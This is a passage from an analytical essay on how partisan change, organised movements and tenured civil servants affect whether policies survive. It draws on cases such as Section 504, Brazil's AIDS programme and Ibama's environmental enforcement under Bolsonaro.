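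Good Authority's *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election* reports that Congress was twice as likely to end a programme when the majority party that enacted it lost 10 per cent of its seats across the two chambers, and 80 per cent less likely when that party gained 10 per cent. Programme terminations spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when Republicans had also just won the Senate, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

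The importance of a doubling in risk depends on the starting risk. If a programme has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any year, it has about a 96 per cent chance of surviving four years. If the annual risk doubles to 2 per cent, the chance of surviving is still about 92 per cent. These starting figures are only an illustration, but they show how a strong partisan effect can coexist with many programmes that outlast their sponsors.

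A programme's age also affects its chances of survival. In a Niskanen Center discussion of the same research, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of changing form or ending during its first decade. If that risk is constant, Congress will transform or end between a third and two-fifths of programmes within ten years. An advocate whose party loses power soon after a rule passes is therefore in a worse position than one whose party stays in power for the rule's first ten years.

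The same 10 per cent loss of seats lowered a programme's spending by only about 0.1 per cent, and a gain raised it by about 0.6 per cent. This fits poorly with the Canadian and Brazilian experience, and with the idea that governments prefer quiet cuts to repeal. One explanation is that neither party objects to many of the 2,059 programmes, so the average change can be small even if a few programmes were cut deeply.

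Berry and colleagues studied changes in Congress, and a party's losses may not fully explain what happens to programmes afterwards. A recession, for instance, can make the majority lose seats and also force its successors to cut spending. Still, the pattern holds across so many programmes that it would be hard to explain without party politics.

Partisanship should matter at least as much for executive orders, which a president can revoke alone. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) found that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors who were ideologically distant from them. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

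### Why friendly parties neglect their own advocates

A government's party label only roughly indicates what it expects to gain from undoing a rule. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party returned to power in 2012 and threatened to downgrade the women's institute that its right-wing rivals had set up. It never did, and in 2015 its president gave ministerial status to the system of equality bodies that the institute coordinated. Hostility also varies among governments that oppose the same cause. Argentina's current government abolished its women's ministry, while a South Korean president promised to abolish his country's but failed.

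Friendly parties can disappoint advocates because they have other priorities, which may win out over the advocates' cause, as class-based redistribution did in Argentina and the fight against poverty did under Rousseff. They may also take the movement's support for granted. If feminists will vote for the left whatever happens to the women's office, a left-wing prime minister loses little by leaving it in the wrong department. A conservative who is losing women's votes may gain more from a visible concession, which probably helps explain Morrison's budget statement in 2021.

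Even a leader who comes to support a cause can begin by acting against it. Soon after Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela, he cut the budget of the National Women's Council. He later called himself a feminist, but he restored the money only after feminists mobilised against the cut.

A sympathetic party may matter most for updating rules. Australia's workplace law survived under conservatives, but an indifferent government would not have strengthened it. Labor passed the original act in 1986 and every major strengthening of it, in 2012 and 2023. The 2023 amendments allowed the responsible agency to publish individual employers' pay gaps, which it first did in 2024, 38 years after the original act.

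## What organised movements outside government add

Some of the officials who wrote a rule will have left by the time a new minister wants to weaken it. Those who remain usually have to keep quiet, because they owe the minister obedience and confidentiality. A movement outside government has no such duties, so it can protect the rule in ways that officials cannot.

An organised movement outside government can watch how the rule works in practice. If a ministry quietly stops inspecting employers, the people the rule protects notice that nobody answers their complaints, and an organisation that collects those complaints can see a pattern. It can then use lawsuits, bad publicity or votes to hurt the government politically for retreating. M in the inequality represents this political damage from undoing a rule. The threat works only if the movement can do without the government's goodwill, which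 is the main reason autonomy matters.

A movement can also say in public what officials may say only in meetings. Some feminists in Banaszak's study relied on this when they gave outside groups arguments against Reagan's policies. A movement also maintains a supply of people who know the subject, so that a friendly government returning after eight years has someone to hire. The AI safety network could maintain a similar supply for AI safety institutes. Some campaigners plan from the start for the years after a policy is adopted, as the British climate campaign did when it asked for legally binding targets.

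Opponents of a rule can organise too. *Reconfiguring State–Movement Relations in the Context of De-democratization* (Krizsán and Roggeband, 2021) describes how churches, conservative family groups and men's rights groups in Europe became skilled at lobbying and litigating against gender equality policies, and some of their members then entered government. M is therefore better understood as the trouble a rule's defenders can make minus the reward its opponents can offer.

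### Violence against women in 70 countries

The best-known statistical evidence that movements matter comes from *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change* (Htun and Weldon, 2012), which compared policies on violence against women in 70 countries from 1975 to 2005. It scored each government from 0 to 10 at ten-year intervals. A country could earn three points for services to victims, such as shelters, three for legal reform, and one each for programmes aimed at vulnerable groups of women, training for professionals such as police officers, prevention campaigns, and administrative reforms such as an agency to coordinate the work.

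The two political scientists then coded the feminist movement in each country for strength and autonomy. A movement counted as autonomous if its organisations made the status of women their main concern and governed themselves. Even an active women's section of a socialist party would not qualify, because the party could overrule it. Strength meant the ability to command public support and attention. They judged it from published accounts of each movement and from signs such as protests and the size of organisations. The coding required judgement, so well-informed people could disagree about a particular country.

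Weldon and Htun used regression analysis to compare the effect of movements with that of other likely causes of policy change. In their 2013 summary, *Feminist Mobilisation and Progressive Policy Change*, they call feminist activism the most important and consistent factor, ahead of left-wing parties, the number of women legislators and national wealth.

They argue this is because parties, unions and even mixed civil rights groups tend to treat violence against women as a side issue. Women who organise separately can set their own priorities, and they were often the first to describe wife-beating and rape as political problems. A woman elected for a left-wing party may agree with them, but she has to use her influence for whatever the party promised.

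The causation could partly run the other way, since a government that funds shelters also creates jobs and meeting places for feminists. A third factor, such as the liberalisation of society, could also raise both the movement's strength and the policy score. Htun and Weldon reduce these worries by following countries over three decades and controlling for several rival causes, but they can't rule out either possibility.

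The larger limitation for studying durability is that the index records only whether a government adopted a measure, so a country with a good law and empty shelters can score as well as one that applies the law. Brazil under Bolsonaro, for example, kept the Maria da Penha Law while the women's secretariat spent nothing on its centres for victims.

In the part of the study that deals with persistence, Htun and Weldon argue that autonomous movements have a lasting effect because they get feminist ideas into international norms. A new national government inherits treaties and regional conventions, and a domestic movement can cite them against it. According to their summary, strong local movements make such agreements effective. A treaty may therefore do little without a local movement to invoke it.

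Htun and Weldon's result seems to conflict with McBride and Mazur's finding that no single factor consistently explained the success of women's movements in 13 democracies. But McBride and Mazur's network combined several policy areas, while Htun and Weldon studied a single issue. Wu's *Searching for Gender Equality* reports the argument that different gender issues involve different actors and interests, so changing policy on each takes something different.

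Htun and Weldon developed this argument in their 2018 book, *The Logics of Gender Justice*. They sort issues by whether a policy mainly concerns the status of all women or the differences in income among them, and by whether it challenges the doctrines of organised religion. Autonomous feminist movements matter most for policy on violence against women, which concerns status and usually challenges no core doctrine. Family law also concerns status, but religious authorities often claim control of it, so the relationship between religion and the state matters more. Left-wing parties and unions have more influence on publicly paid parental leave, which redistributes money.

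A sympathetic party and an organised movement can therefore both be part of the explanation. An advocate probably needs the party more when working on a costly benefit, and the movement more when working against a form of abuse that parties ignore.

Newer data cover more countries and a longer period. *New Dimensions of Global Feminist Influence* (2022), by Summer Forester, Kaitlin Kelly-Thompson, Amber Lusvardi and Laurel Weldon, introduced an index of feminist mobilisation for 126 countries from 1975 to 2015. The index measures movements separately from the policies they seek, so researchers could use it to check whether a rule adopted under a strong movement decays when the movement weakens. They would also need yearly records of budgets and enforcement, which are much harder to collect for 126 countries than the texts of laws.

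### Section 504 and the American disability movement

Following a single rule from drafting to attempted repeal can show who did what. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which was one sentence long, banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money. It covered most American hospitals, universities and school systems.

Richard Scotch interviewed participants for his book *From Good Will to Civil Rights* and found that Senate committee staff wrote the sentence and added it to a bill that renewed job training for disabled people. The staff worried that employers and institutions would turn the trainees away, and they copied the wording of the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Congress held no hearings on the sentence and hardly discussed it. President Richard Nixon vetoed two versions of the bill, mainly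 because of its cost, and signed a third in September 1973. Disabled activists had protested against the vetoes, but insiders were decisive at this step, because the activists had not asked for the sentence and many learned of it afterwards.

David Pettinicchio generalises from this sequence in *Politics of Empowerment* (2019). He argues that entrepreneurs inside government, mainly members of Congress and their staff, turned disability from a welfare question into a civil rights question before a mass movement demanded the change. The movement grew later, largely to defend what the law had promised. The aides only just meet the definition of insider advocates, because the movement whose cause they advanced was still small and divided by type of disability.

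The statute did not define discrimination against a disabled person. A university that admits a wheelchair user on equal terms but teaches every class up a flight of stairs has treated everyone the same and still excluded her. Lawyers in the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had to decide whether the university must move the class, build a ramp or do nothing. Led by John Wodatch, these lawyers, who had experience with race and sex discrimination, decided that equal treatment could require institutions to change their buildings and practices, within limits. Congress helped in 1974 by broadening the definition of a disabled person, which had been limited to employment prospects. The lawyers consulted disabled activists but made the main choices themselves, so insiders were decisive here too.

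However, the lawyers inside the department could not sign the regulation themselves. Only the secretary could, and two Republican secretaries, Caspar Weinberger and then David Mathews, left the drafts unsigned. Universities and hospitals feared the cost, and Mathews had doubts about the rule's scope. The statute set no deadline, so the lawyers could do nothing more.

James Cherry, a disabled man outside government, sued with the help of a public interest law clinic, and in July 1976 a federal judge ruled in *Cherry v. Mathews* that the department had to issue the regulation. The ruling ended the argument over whether there would be a regulation but set no firm date for it, and Mathews left office in January 1977 without signing it.

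Jimmy Carter had promised action during his campaign, but Joseph Califano, his secretary of health, education and welfare, wanted to review the draft regulation before signing it. Activists heard that Califano's staff were considering changes, including arrangements that would let some institutions send disabled people elsewhere instead of adapting. The American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities, a federation of disability groups, gave him until 4 April 1977 to sign the regulation unchanged. When he did not, protesters entered the department's offices in Washington and several other cities on 5 April.

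Most of the occupations ended within a day or two. In Washington, officials refused to let food in. In San Francisco, more than 100 people stayed in the federal building for over three weeks, some without the attendants, equipment or medicines they used at home. The Black Panther Party, a black political organisation from nearby Oakland, brought hot meals, and unions and churches also helped. Two sympathetic congressmen held a hearing inside the building, where an official from the department had to explain the possible changes to the people they would affect.

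Judith Heumann, one of the leaders in San Francisco, had worked in 1974 for the chairman of the Senate committee that handled disability law. She used what she had learned there in her work outside government, so the people in this story are harder to sort into insiders and outsiders than the decisions are.

Califano signed the regulation on 28 April 1977, with its main provisions intact. The protesters brought the date forward and made it much harder to add exemptions, though he might have signed a regulation without them, since the court and the president's promise both put pressure on him to do so. Outsiders were decisive at this step, but officials had written the text they were defending.

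In 1981 the Reagan administration's task force on regulatory relief, chaired by Vice President George H. W. Bush, put the regulation on a list of rules to review, and advocates obtained draft changes that would have weakened it. By then the movement had professional lawyers, including those at the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, which was founded in 1979 and organised opposition across the country. Arlene Mayerson, one of the fund's lawyers, recalled that people sent the administration more than 40,000 cards and letters.

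The movement also had access to Bush's office through Evan Kemp, a disabled Republican lawyer who ran an advocacy group and was a friend of Bush's counsel, C. Boyden Gray. Kemp argued that the regulation helped disabled people become independent, an aim conservatives shared. In March 1983 Bush wrote to Kemp that the administration would leave the regulation alone. Outsiders were decisive again, but it is hard to say whether the letters or the friendship mattered more. The letters alone might have looked like complaints from Democrats, and Kemp's argument would have had less weight without evidence that many people cared.

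The same movement lost a related fight in those years. In 1979 the Department of Transportation issued rules requiring accessible public transport. Transit companies challenged them, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that Section 504 did not authorise such heavy demands. The department then let cities choose cheaper alternatives, such as separate van services. The transit companies were organised and had large costs to avoid, and they could win before judges who did not have to respond to letters or sit-ins.

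In 1984 the Supreme Court narrowed Title IX so that it covered only the education programme that received federal money. The ruling also threatened Section 504, because the two laws used similar wording. Women's, black, older people's and disability organisations campaigned together for a law to correct this, which Congress passed in 1988 over Reagan's veto. A movement can share the work of defending its law with other groups whose laws use similar wording.

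Pettinicchio is less impressed by how much these efforts improved people's lives. Disabled Americans' employment and earnings remained poor for decades after Congress gave them legal rights. The movement did well at preserving the rule and its purpose, but was much less successful at ensuring that it was applied in practice.

### The movement that Brazilian officials built

Unlike the aides who drafted Section 504, officials in Brazil's national AIDS programme set out to create a movement, because they needed help against other parts of the state.

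In 1996 José Sarney, president of the Brazilian Senate, introduced the bill that guaranteed all Brazilians access to AIDS treatment. At the time, the World Bank favoured prevention and considered treatment an inefficient use of scarce money, so Brazil had to pay for the treatment itself. Rich, in *State-Sponsored Activism*, asks why the policy kept working over the following years. Religious conservatives in Congress opposed condoms and needle exchanges, as did many governors and mayors, who ran most of the services.

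Rich compares the AIDS programme with Brazil's general public health system, known as SUS. Reformers had once thought both were successes, but SUS programmes did worse over time on access, quality and investment. By 2010 Brazilians were calling AIDS policy "the SUS that actually worked". The two shared a country, a constitution and presidents, so the party in power cannot explain the difference. But the comparison cannot separate the movement's effect from the effects of the AIDS programme's own World Bank loans and its management team's unusual freedom.

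Rich finds that activists filed the lawsuits behind nearly all of the court decisions that reinforced AIDS policy. They also organised the congressional caucuses behind almost all of the laws that strengthened benefits and protection, and they often told journalists when governments misused the policy. Rich accepts that capable officials, who usually get the credit, mattered too. Lawsuits, legislative organising and press exposure are close to a full list of what a movement can do for a rule after it is adopted.

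The movement began on its own in the 1980s, in the few states where the epidemic first took hold. It expanded after the national government handed much of the responsibility for AIDS policy to states and cities in the early 2000s, which left officials in Brasília unable to make sure that anyone carried the policy out. These officials mobilised local organisations to watch mayors and governors and to argue for the policy, which Rich (2018), in *Grassroots Bureaucracy*, describes as a way of regulating local politicians.

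Officials gave grants to community groups that had never worked on AIDS and invited them onto policymaking bodies. Rich (2022), in *HIV/AIDS Policy in Brazil*, adds that they paid for advocacy and travel to meetings, and passed on inside information. Some groups took courses on recording rights violations and suing other public bodies. At its peak, advocacy received 37 per cent of the programme's money for civil society.

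The new groups were mostly interested in providing services, and many knew little about lobbying. This alarmed the established AIDS organisations, who feared that inexperienced "civil society representatives" would sit on government committees and give away what the movement had won. They built a national federation with branches in all 26 states, where they taught the newcomers the movement's aims and methods. Rich argues that neither the officials nor the older activists could have built the movement alone, since the officials had money and access but the activists had the skills.

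She says the number of groups grew from around a dozen in a few large cities to more than a thousand across the country. PRB, an American population research organisation, cites a World Bank count that shows less dramatic growth, from 120 registered groups in 1992 to more than 500 in 1998. The two counts probably use different definitions. But if the World Bank's is roughly right, much of the growth came before responsibility moved to the states and cities, when local obstruction was not yet the officials' main reason to encourage it.

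Many of the officials had come from outside. More than half of the programme's team of about 200 had worked in AIDS organisations, schools of public health or health departments. It may therefore be more accurate to say that the movement used the state to expand than that the state sponsored it. *Pursuing Centralization amidst Decentralization*, a separate study of the AIDS bureaucracy, attributes the officials' success to long-standing partnerships with activists who shared their beliefs, rather than to money or technical skill.

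Results varied by place in a way that fits the argument. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HIV Prevention in Brazil* (2025), new HIV cases were rising in 2009 among young gay men and, in smaller cities, among poor women. Health services and advocacy were weakest in those smaller cities. Infection rates were also rising in cities that had neglected their HIV programmes after the transfer of power. Because weak services and weak advocacy occurred together, we can't tell from these figures which caused the rise in infections.

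### Brazil's AIDS programme after 2016

Rich's account of the movement's expansion covers 1998 to 2010, when both presidents, Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Lula, supported the programme. In those years the movement had to defend it against Congress, governors and mayors, but never against the president, though that later changed in stages.

The first signs of decline came under Rousseff, who belonged to Lula's party. *The HIV epidemic and human rights violations in Brazil* reports that money and support fell for work against stigma and for the rights of groups such as sex workers, though the government still endorsed such work in speeches. In 2013 the health ministry withdrew a campaign in which sex workers spoke of being happy in their work. After Rousseff's removal in 2016, Michel Temer's government froze federal spending in real terms for 20 years, which limited the whole health system.

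The department's staff still gave the programme some continuity. Adele Benzaken, who became the department's director in 2016, expanded the use of PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, under Temer's conservative government. She lost her job on 10 January 2019, nine days after Bolsonaro took office, according to Sexuality Policy Watch's *ABIA concerned after Director of Department of HIV/AIDS and STIs exonerated* ("exonerated" is a literal translation of the Portuguese for "dismissed"). But most of the new managers were career officials from the health ministry. Until early May, technicians told Sexuality Policy Watch that the ministry was running policy "without major changes".

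On 17 May a presidential decree reorganised the ministry, moving AIDS from its own department into one for chronic conditions and sexually transmitted infections. The old department had existed for more than 30 years and, as BMJ noted, had provided continuity through several changes of president. Networks and organisations across the AIDS movement signed a joint statement, published by Sexuality Policy Watch, that called the decree the end of Brazil's AIDS programme.

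The ministry said the change would integrate related services. There is a reasonable case for this, since many people with HIV now live for decades with a treatable condition and some also have tuberculosis or hepatitis. ABIA, one of the country's oldest AIDS organisations, argued in *Understanding the dismantling of the AIDS response in Brazil* (2019) that the new structure would not bring the areas closer together. ABIA had a stake in the old arrangement, but later decisions made the ministry's explanation harder to believe. According to research by the historians Marcos Cueto and Gabriel Lopes, summarised in Fiocruz's *Study analyzes the causes of the setback of the national AIDS policy*, the government also suspended contracts with public laboratories that made generic drugs, abolished councils through which activists took part in policy, and cancelled a national policy of free needle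 exchanges.

The movement protested immediately, but the decree stood. In the inequality, L was low because the president could reorganise a ministry by decree, and M had little effect on a president whose supporters disliked the people the movement represented. People could sue for treatment under the 1996 law, but no comparable law required a department for AIDS.

The four elements of durability therefore fared differently. The right to treatment survived, and the public health system continued to supply the drugs. The department ceased to be a separate body, prevention lost part of its purpose, and the earlier freeze put pressure on resources. *Implications of the Bolsonaro government for the prevention and treatment of HIV/AIDS* describes the changes more strongly, as the dismantling of both prevention and treatment. When Lula returned in 2023, his government restored a department with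 HIV and AIDS in its name, and could do so as quickly as Bolsonaro had removed the old one.

The movement may also have been weaker by 2019 than Rich's account suggests. Helena Achcar, whose research Agência FAPESP reports, found that AIDS activism had fragmented and become less political. She attributes this more to changes in who the activists were than to a shortage of money. The epidemic had moved towards poorer Brazilians, whose immediate needs differed from those of the activists of the 1980s, and health policy priorities had changed. Effective treatment probably also contributed, because people who expect to live a normal lifespan have less reason to protest.

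### When the state pays for its critics

Money was a problem, even if it was not the main one. In a January 2019 statement published by Sexuality Policy Watch, ABIA opposed any cuts to public funding for civil society groups, calling that funding essential to their participation. A movement that needs public money to participate can lose that money under a hostile minister.

A government that funds a movement can quieten it in two ways. It can threaten to withdraw a group's grant, and the group may soften its criticism before anyone makes the threat. It can also pay for services but not advocacy, so that the group stays busy and solvent but stops campaigning. Harper's government did this in Canada when it stopped funding advocacy by women's groups.

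In the pay law example, a strong movement, with M at 6, meant that the government would lose 9 by cutting the office's budget, more than the 8 it would gain. But suppose ministry grants pay most of the movement's staff. The government can end those grants in its first budget, wait for M to fall back to 2, and cut the office a year later, losing only 5. The movement looked strong enough when the law passed, but part of its strength depended on grants the government could end.

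Rich disagrees with scholars who expect state funding to make a movement compliant. Brazilian activists kept making independent demands and using public pressure, sometimes with encouragement from the officials who funded them. She argues that this happened because officials in different parts of the state had different goals. The AIDS officials wanted a movement that could frighten governors and members of Congress.

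This explains why the money did not silence the activists, but they were most independent where their interests matched the funder's. Their independence is therefore weaker evidence of how freely they would have criticised the AIDS programme itself. In 2019 they criticised the ministry harshly, which counts against the idea that officials had bought them. But speaking freely did not bring back the money, committees or sympathetic officials that had made their advocacy effective.

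Krizsán and Roggeband found a similar weakness in Croatia, Hungary and Poland. After communism, many feminist organisations there worked mainly with state institutions and put less effort into mass membership. This "transactional" activism produced several of the region's few major successes on gender equality. But it depended on cooperative officials, and populist governments opposed to gender equality took office in Hungary in 2010 and Poland in 2015. Such governments could cut funding, order repeated audits and give the movement's place in policymaking to its opponents. Krizsán and Roggeband conclude that feminists in such countries need methods beyond partnership with the state.

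The activists interviewed in *Learning from Experience* (2004), published by the international women's rights association AWID, disagreed about when to work from the inside. Anita Nayar helped run the Women's Caucus at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. About 100 women took part in the official negotiations while hundreds more criticised the drafts and protested outside. Nayar estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the final text could be traced to the caucus, though as an organiser she was assessing her own success. She also described tension between the women close to the negotiations, who counted small steps as victories, and others who doubted that a change of wording was worth a year's work.

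In 1999 the government of Zimbabwe appointed Yvonne Mahlunge to its constitutional commission without asking her, and she refused to join. Women made up only 13 per cent of its members, and she thought the government wanted a young gender expert to make the process look legitimate. She stayed with an independent assembly that reserved half of its officer posts for women. Women from both bodies still worked together on a charter, and voters rejected the government's draft constitution in a referendum.

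Doug Hellinger had more access but achieved less. His organisation coordinated the civil society side of a World Bank review of its lending conditions and at times dealt directly with the bank's president. He concluded that the bank's officials were unwilling or unable to change anything that affected powerful members, and that future pressure should come from outside. The World Commission on Dams was more independent of the bank and produced a report that campaigners liked, but according to Hellinger, the bank refused to act on the recommendations.

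Outside pressure also has limits. In October 2016 large protests by Polish women led the governing party to drop a bill that would have banned almost all abortions. Four years later the Constitutional Tribunal, most of whose judges the same party had chosen, struck down the legal ground for nearly all lawful abortions in Poland. Even larger protests followed. The government waited three months to publish the ruling, which then took effect.

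## What secure government careers protect and what they do not

Career officials know which records an inspector relies on and why a regulation contains an odd exemption. A movement can sue a ministry, but it seldom knows these details. Career officials also often outlast the people who appoint them. In Brazil's AIDS department, career staff kept the policy running largely unchanged for months after Bolsonaro's government dismissed their director. The knowledge and cooperation of such officials largely determine A, the administrative cost in the inequality.

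This knowledge takes years to build, and an official who expects to lose the job at the next election has little reason to acquire it. This may explain why a government would want officials it cannot easily dismiss.

### Slackers and zealots

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modeled this idea as a game between a legislature and an official. The official may be a "zealot", who cares about the results of policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell which type it has hired. Despite the name, a zealot can hold quite moderate views. Insider advocates are zealots in this sense, though a zealot need not have a movement's support.

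The game lasts two terms and runs as follows:

1. The legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default.
2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert.
3. Circumstances change in a way that will affect the outcome of the policy. Only an expert can see how.
4. The official chooses a policy within the limits.
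5. The official decides whether to stay or to take a better-paid job elsewhere. An official who wants to stay keeps the post with a fixed probability, which represents job security.
6. If the official stays, the legislature sets discretion for the second term and can give an expert more of it. Otherwise a new official starts from the first step.

Much of the expertise in the model is useful only in the official's current job. Few other employers would pay for mastery of an agency's records system and the details of its rules. The official also has to acquire the expertise at the start and gets most of the benefit later, if at all. Gailmard and Patty assume that a zealot would gain too little from one term to justify acquiring it, but enough from two.

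A slacker never learns, because learning brings no extra pay, and leaves after the first term. A zealot will accept the lower salary and stay if the second term offers enough influence over policy. Discretion therefore rewards only zealots, and job security gives them time to benefit from it. Both are necessary in the model, because an official without discretion has no reason to learn, even in a secure job, and an official without security may lose the job before benefiting from what they learned.

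This leaves two possible outcomes. In one, which Gailmard and Patty compare to a "regime of clerkship", officials have no discretion, learn nothing and soon leave. In the other, "politicized competence", the zealots become experts and stay. The legislature would prefer neutral experts who carry out whatever it wants, but it cannot get them because the model gives it no way to pay slackers to learn. That assumption roughly fits the American civil service, which had only recently begun to use financial incentives, and only on a limited scale. It would be a much poorer fit for an employer that pays large bonuses for expertise.

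Another result is that zealots have less reason to build expertise when there are many of them. An official who expects a committed successor can leave for a better salary and let the successor do the work. An office full of advocates might therefore have more trouble keeping its experts than one where each advocate feels irreplaceable.

An elected government gets expertise by giving up some control over policy. Suppose the legislature wants a result of 0, an expert official wants 2, and circumstances push the result up or down by 5. A clerk who follows the default policy misses the legislature's ideal by 5. An expert with full discretion corrects for circumstances and produces 2 every time, so the legislature does better with the expert. If circumstances moved the result by only 1, the clerk would be the better choice. The clerk would also be better if circumstances still moved the result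 by 5 but the expert wanted 7, although the legislature could reduce the harm by limiting the expert's discretion. Giving officials job security is therefore not worth the lost control when the policy is simple or when officials want something very different from what the government wants.

The model has no elections, so the same legislature, with the same aims, sits in both terms. But whether a rule lasts depends on what happens when a new legislature wants something else.

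### When it pays an official to learn

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of job security. Suppose an official must put in 6 units of effort to gain expertise that is worth 4 units to that official in each of two terms. If q is the chance of keeping the post for the second term, the expected value of learning is 4 + 4q. Learning is worthwhile only if this is at least 6, so q must be at least one half.

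For an official with a 0.9 chance of keeping the post, expertise is worth 7.6, and learning brings a gain of 1.6. For a second official with a 0.2 chance, expertise is worth 4.8, and learning would bring a loss of 1.2. The second official may be as committed as the first and do the daily work well, but will sensibly skip the years of study that would make the office hard to replace.

Pay changes the threshold for q. If a job elsewhere is worth 1 more per term than the government post, staying brings a net 3 in the second term, and q has to be at least two thirds. If the difference is 3, even a guaranteed post gives only 5, so no amount of job security is enough. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended the argument to pay and promotion, and concluded that agencies whose expertise is valuable in the private sector need quite different personnel policies from other agencies. AI safety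 institutes are in the first group because they compete with AI companies for technical staff.

A hostile minister can also change this calculation without dismissing anyone. Even if the official is certain to keep the post, the second term might be worth 1 instead of 4 if the new minister will ignore expert advice. The total benefit of learning is then 5, which is less than the 6 it takes.

### What happens to American officials after elections

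Career officials in the American federal government have had strong job security for decades, so their behaviour after elections shows how much that security achieves. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) studied who left government in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*. According to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, their personnel records covered 3.5 million federal employees between 1988 and 2011, a period with four presidential transitions.

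The civil service as a whole was very stable, but departures of senior career officials rose after presidential elections, most of all in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. In the working-paper version, Bolton and colleagues estimated that political factors increased senior civil service turnover by 30.9 per cent in some agencies during a president's first three years. This increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 senior officials would have left anyway, about 13 would leave. The estimate is for the agencies most affected and is not a government-wide average.

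The same research found suggestive evidence that some lower-level executives stay longer when posts above them become vacant, because they hope for promotion. This would replace some of the lost experience, although the person promoted may not share the commitments of the person who left.

These officials left even though they had tenure. The model's explanation is that senior staff accept lower pay because they have influence, and they usually lose some of it when a new president disagrees with their agency. But personnel records don't show why people left, and some of these officials may have been close to retirement and chosen a convenient time to go.

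In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) observed individuals' politics more directly by matching federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees arrived and left as their party gained and lost power. They found no such cycle in the civil service, where a sizable share of officials were working under leaders from the opposing party at any time.

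The two results seem inconsistent because they measure different things. Bolton and colleagues compared agencies and found the effect among senior staff, while Spenkuch and colleagues tracked the party affiliation of individual employees throughout the civil service. Extra departures among a few thousand senior people would be hard to see in a workforce of about 2 million. They could still matter a great deal to a particular rule if the people who understood it left.

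Spenkuch and colleagues also asked whether officials perform worse under a president they oppose. They compared the same procurement officers, whose contracts leave a record of costs, before and after a change of president. When officer and president were on different sides, cost overruns were higher by about 8 per cent of the average overrun. If contracts normally ran 10 per cent over budget, these would run about 10.8 per cent over. The researchers think lower morale is the most likely explanation.

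That effect is modest, but procurement is mostly uncontroversial work. An official told to weaken a regulation she spent ten years writing might react more strongly. Neither study can test Gailmard and Patty's main claim, because nearly all the career officials in them had tenure and neither had a comparable group without it.

### Brazil's environmental officials under Bolsonaro

Brazil's constitution gives career civil servants tenure after three years. The state can then dismiss them only after a final court judgment, a disciplinary process or a formal performance review. In *Bureaucratic Activism*, Rebecca Abers (2019) studied environment ministry officials who used their secure jobs and specialised knowledge to pursue environmental causes. Under earlier governments, they had some freedom to use that knowledge.

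Tenure protects a civil servant's employment, but ministers can give and take away management jobs as they like. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro had campaigned against what he called an "industry" of environmental fines. His government could not dismiss the staff of Ibama, the federal agency that enforces environmental law. In March 2019, however, Ibama removed José Augusto Morelli, who had fined Bolsonaro in 2012 for fishing in a protected area, as head of its air operations centre. In April 2020, after a large operation against illegal mining on indigenous land, it removed Renê Luiz de Oliveira and Hugo Loss, two career officials who coordinated its enforcement work. All three remained civil servants.

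The government also restricted what officials could say. In 2019 the ministry took control of the agencies' dealings with the press. In 2021 ICMBio, the agency that manages protected areas, required its researchers to get authorisation before publishing scientific work.

Procedural changes also undermined the inspectors' work. A 2019 decree introduced conciliation hearings for people who had received environmental fines, but Human Rights Watch reported in May 2020 that the government had held only five since the procedure began in October 2019. Inspectors could still issue fines, but almost nobody had to pay them. In April 2021 a new procedure gave superiors more control over penalties, and hundreds of Ibama employees signed a letter warning that the change had halted enforcement.

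Michelle Morais de Sá e Silva (2022), in *Policy Dismantling by Capacity Manipulation*, argues that Bolsonaro's government dismantled policies by interfering with the bureaucracy's ability to carry them out, which was easier than abolishing them. Story, Lotta and Tavares (2023), in *(Mis)Led by an Outsider*, studied how this sort of management affects staff. The Brazilian civil servants they surveyed reported more abusive supervision if their bosses came from outside the organisation, and this was associated with disengagement and silence. The survey cannot rule out that unhappy employees judge their bosses more harshly, but the pattern fits what Ibama's staff described.

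The Brazilian case suggests a correction to A. Officials can make a rule difficult to undo when the government needs their work, for example to draft a repeal or defend it in court. They have much less power when the government wants them to stop doing something, because a minister can halt work in an office that dislikes him as easily as in a loyal one.

Tenure also did not ensure that inspectors who retired were replaced. Human Rights Watch counted about 1,600 Ibama inspectors in 2009 and 780 in 2019, and most of that fall happened before Bolsonaro took office. Annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. Weaker enforcement was probably one cause, along with high prices for beef and soya and the president's open sympathy for people who cleared land.

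But when Lula returned in 2023, Loss went back to running enforcement operations, and because other experienced staff had also remained, the new government did not have to spend years training inspectors first. Deforestation fell to about 9,000 square kilometres in 2023 and 6,300 in 2024. Tenure seems to have helped the rules most by shortening their recovery, though that recovery came too late for the forest people had cleared in the meantime.

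### The American Schedule Policy/Career rule

Bolsonaro had to work around tenure, but the second Trump administration has tried to remove it from the officials with most influence over policy. Trump first ordered this in October 2020 under the name "Schedule F". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*, the government never implemented that order, and Joe Biden cancelled it soon after he took office in 2021. Biden's personnel office added a regulation in 2024 to make a revival harder. Trump restored the order in an amended form on his first day back in office. In February 2026 his Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule that created the new category, Schedule Policy/Career, and rescinded the Biden regulation, which had delayed the change by about a year.

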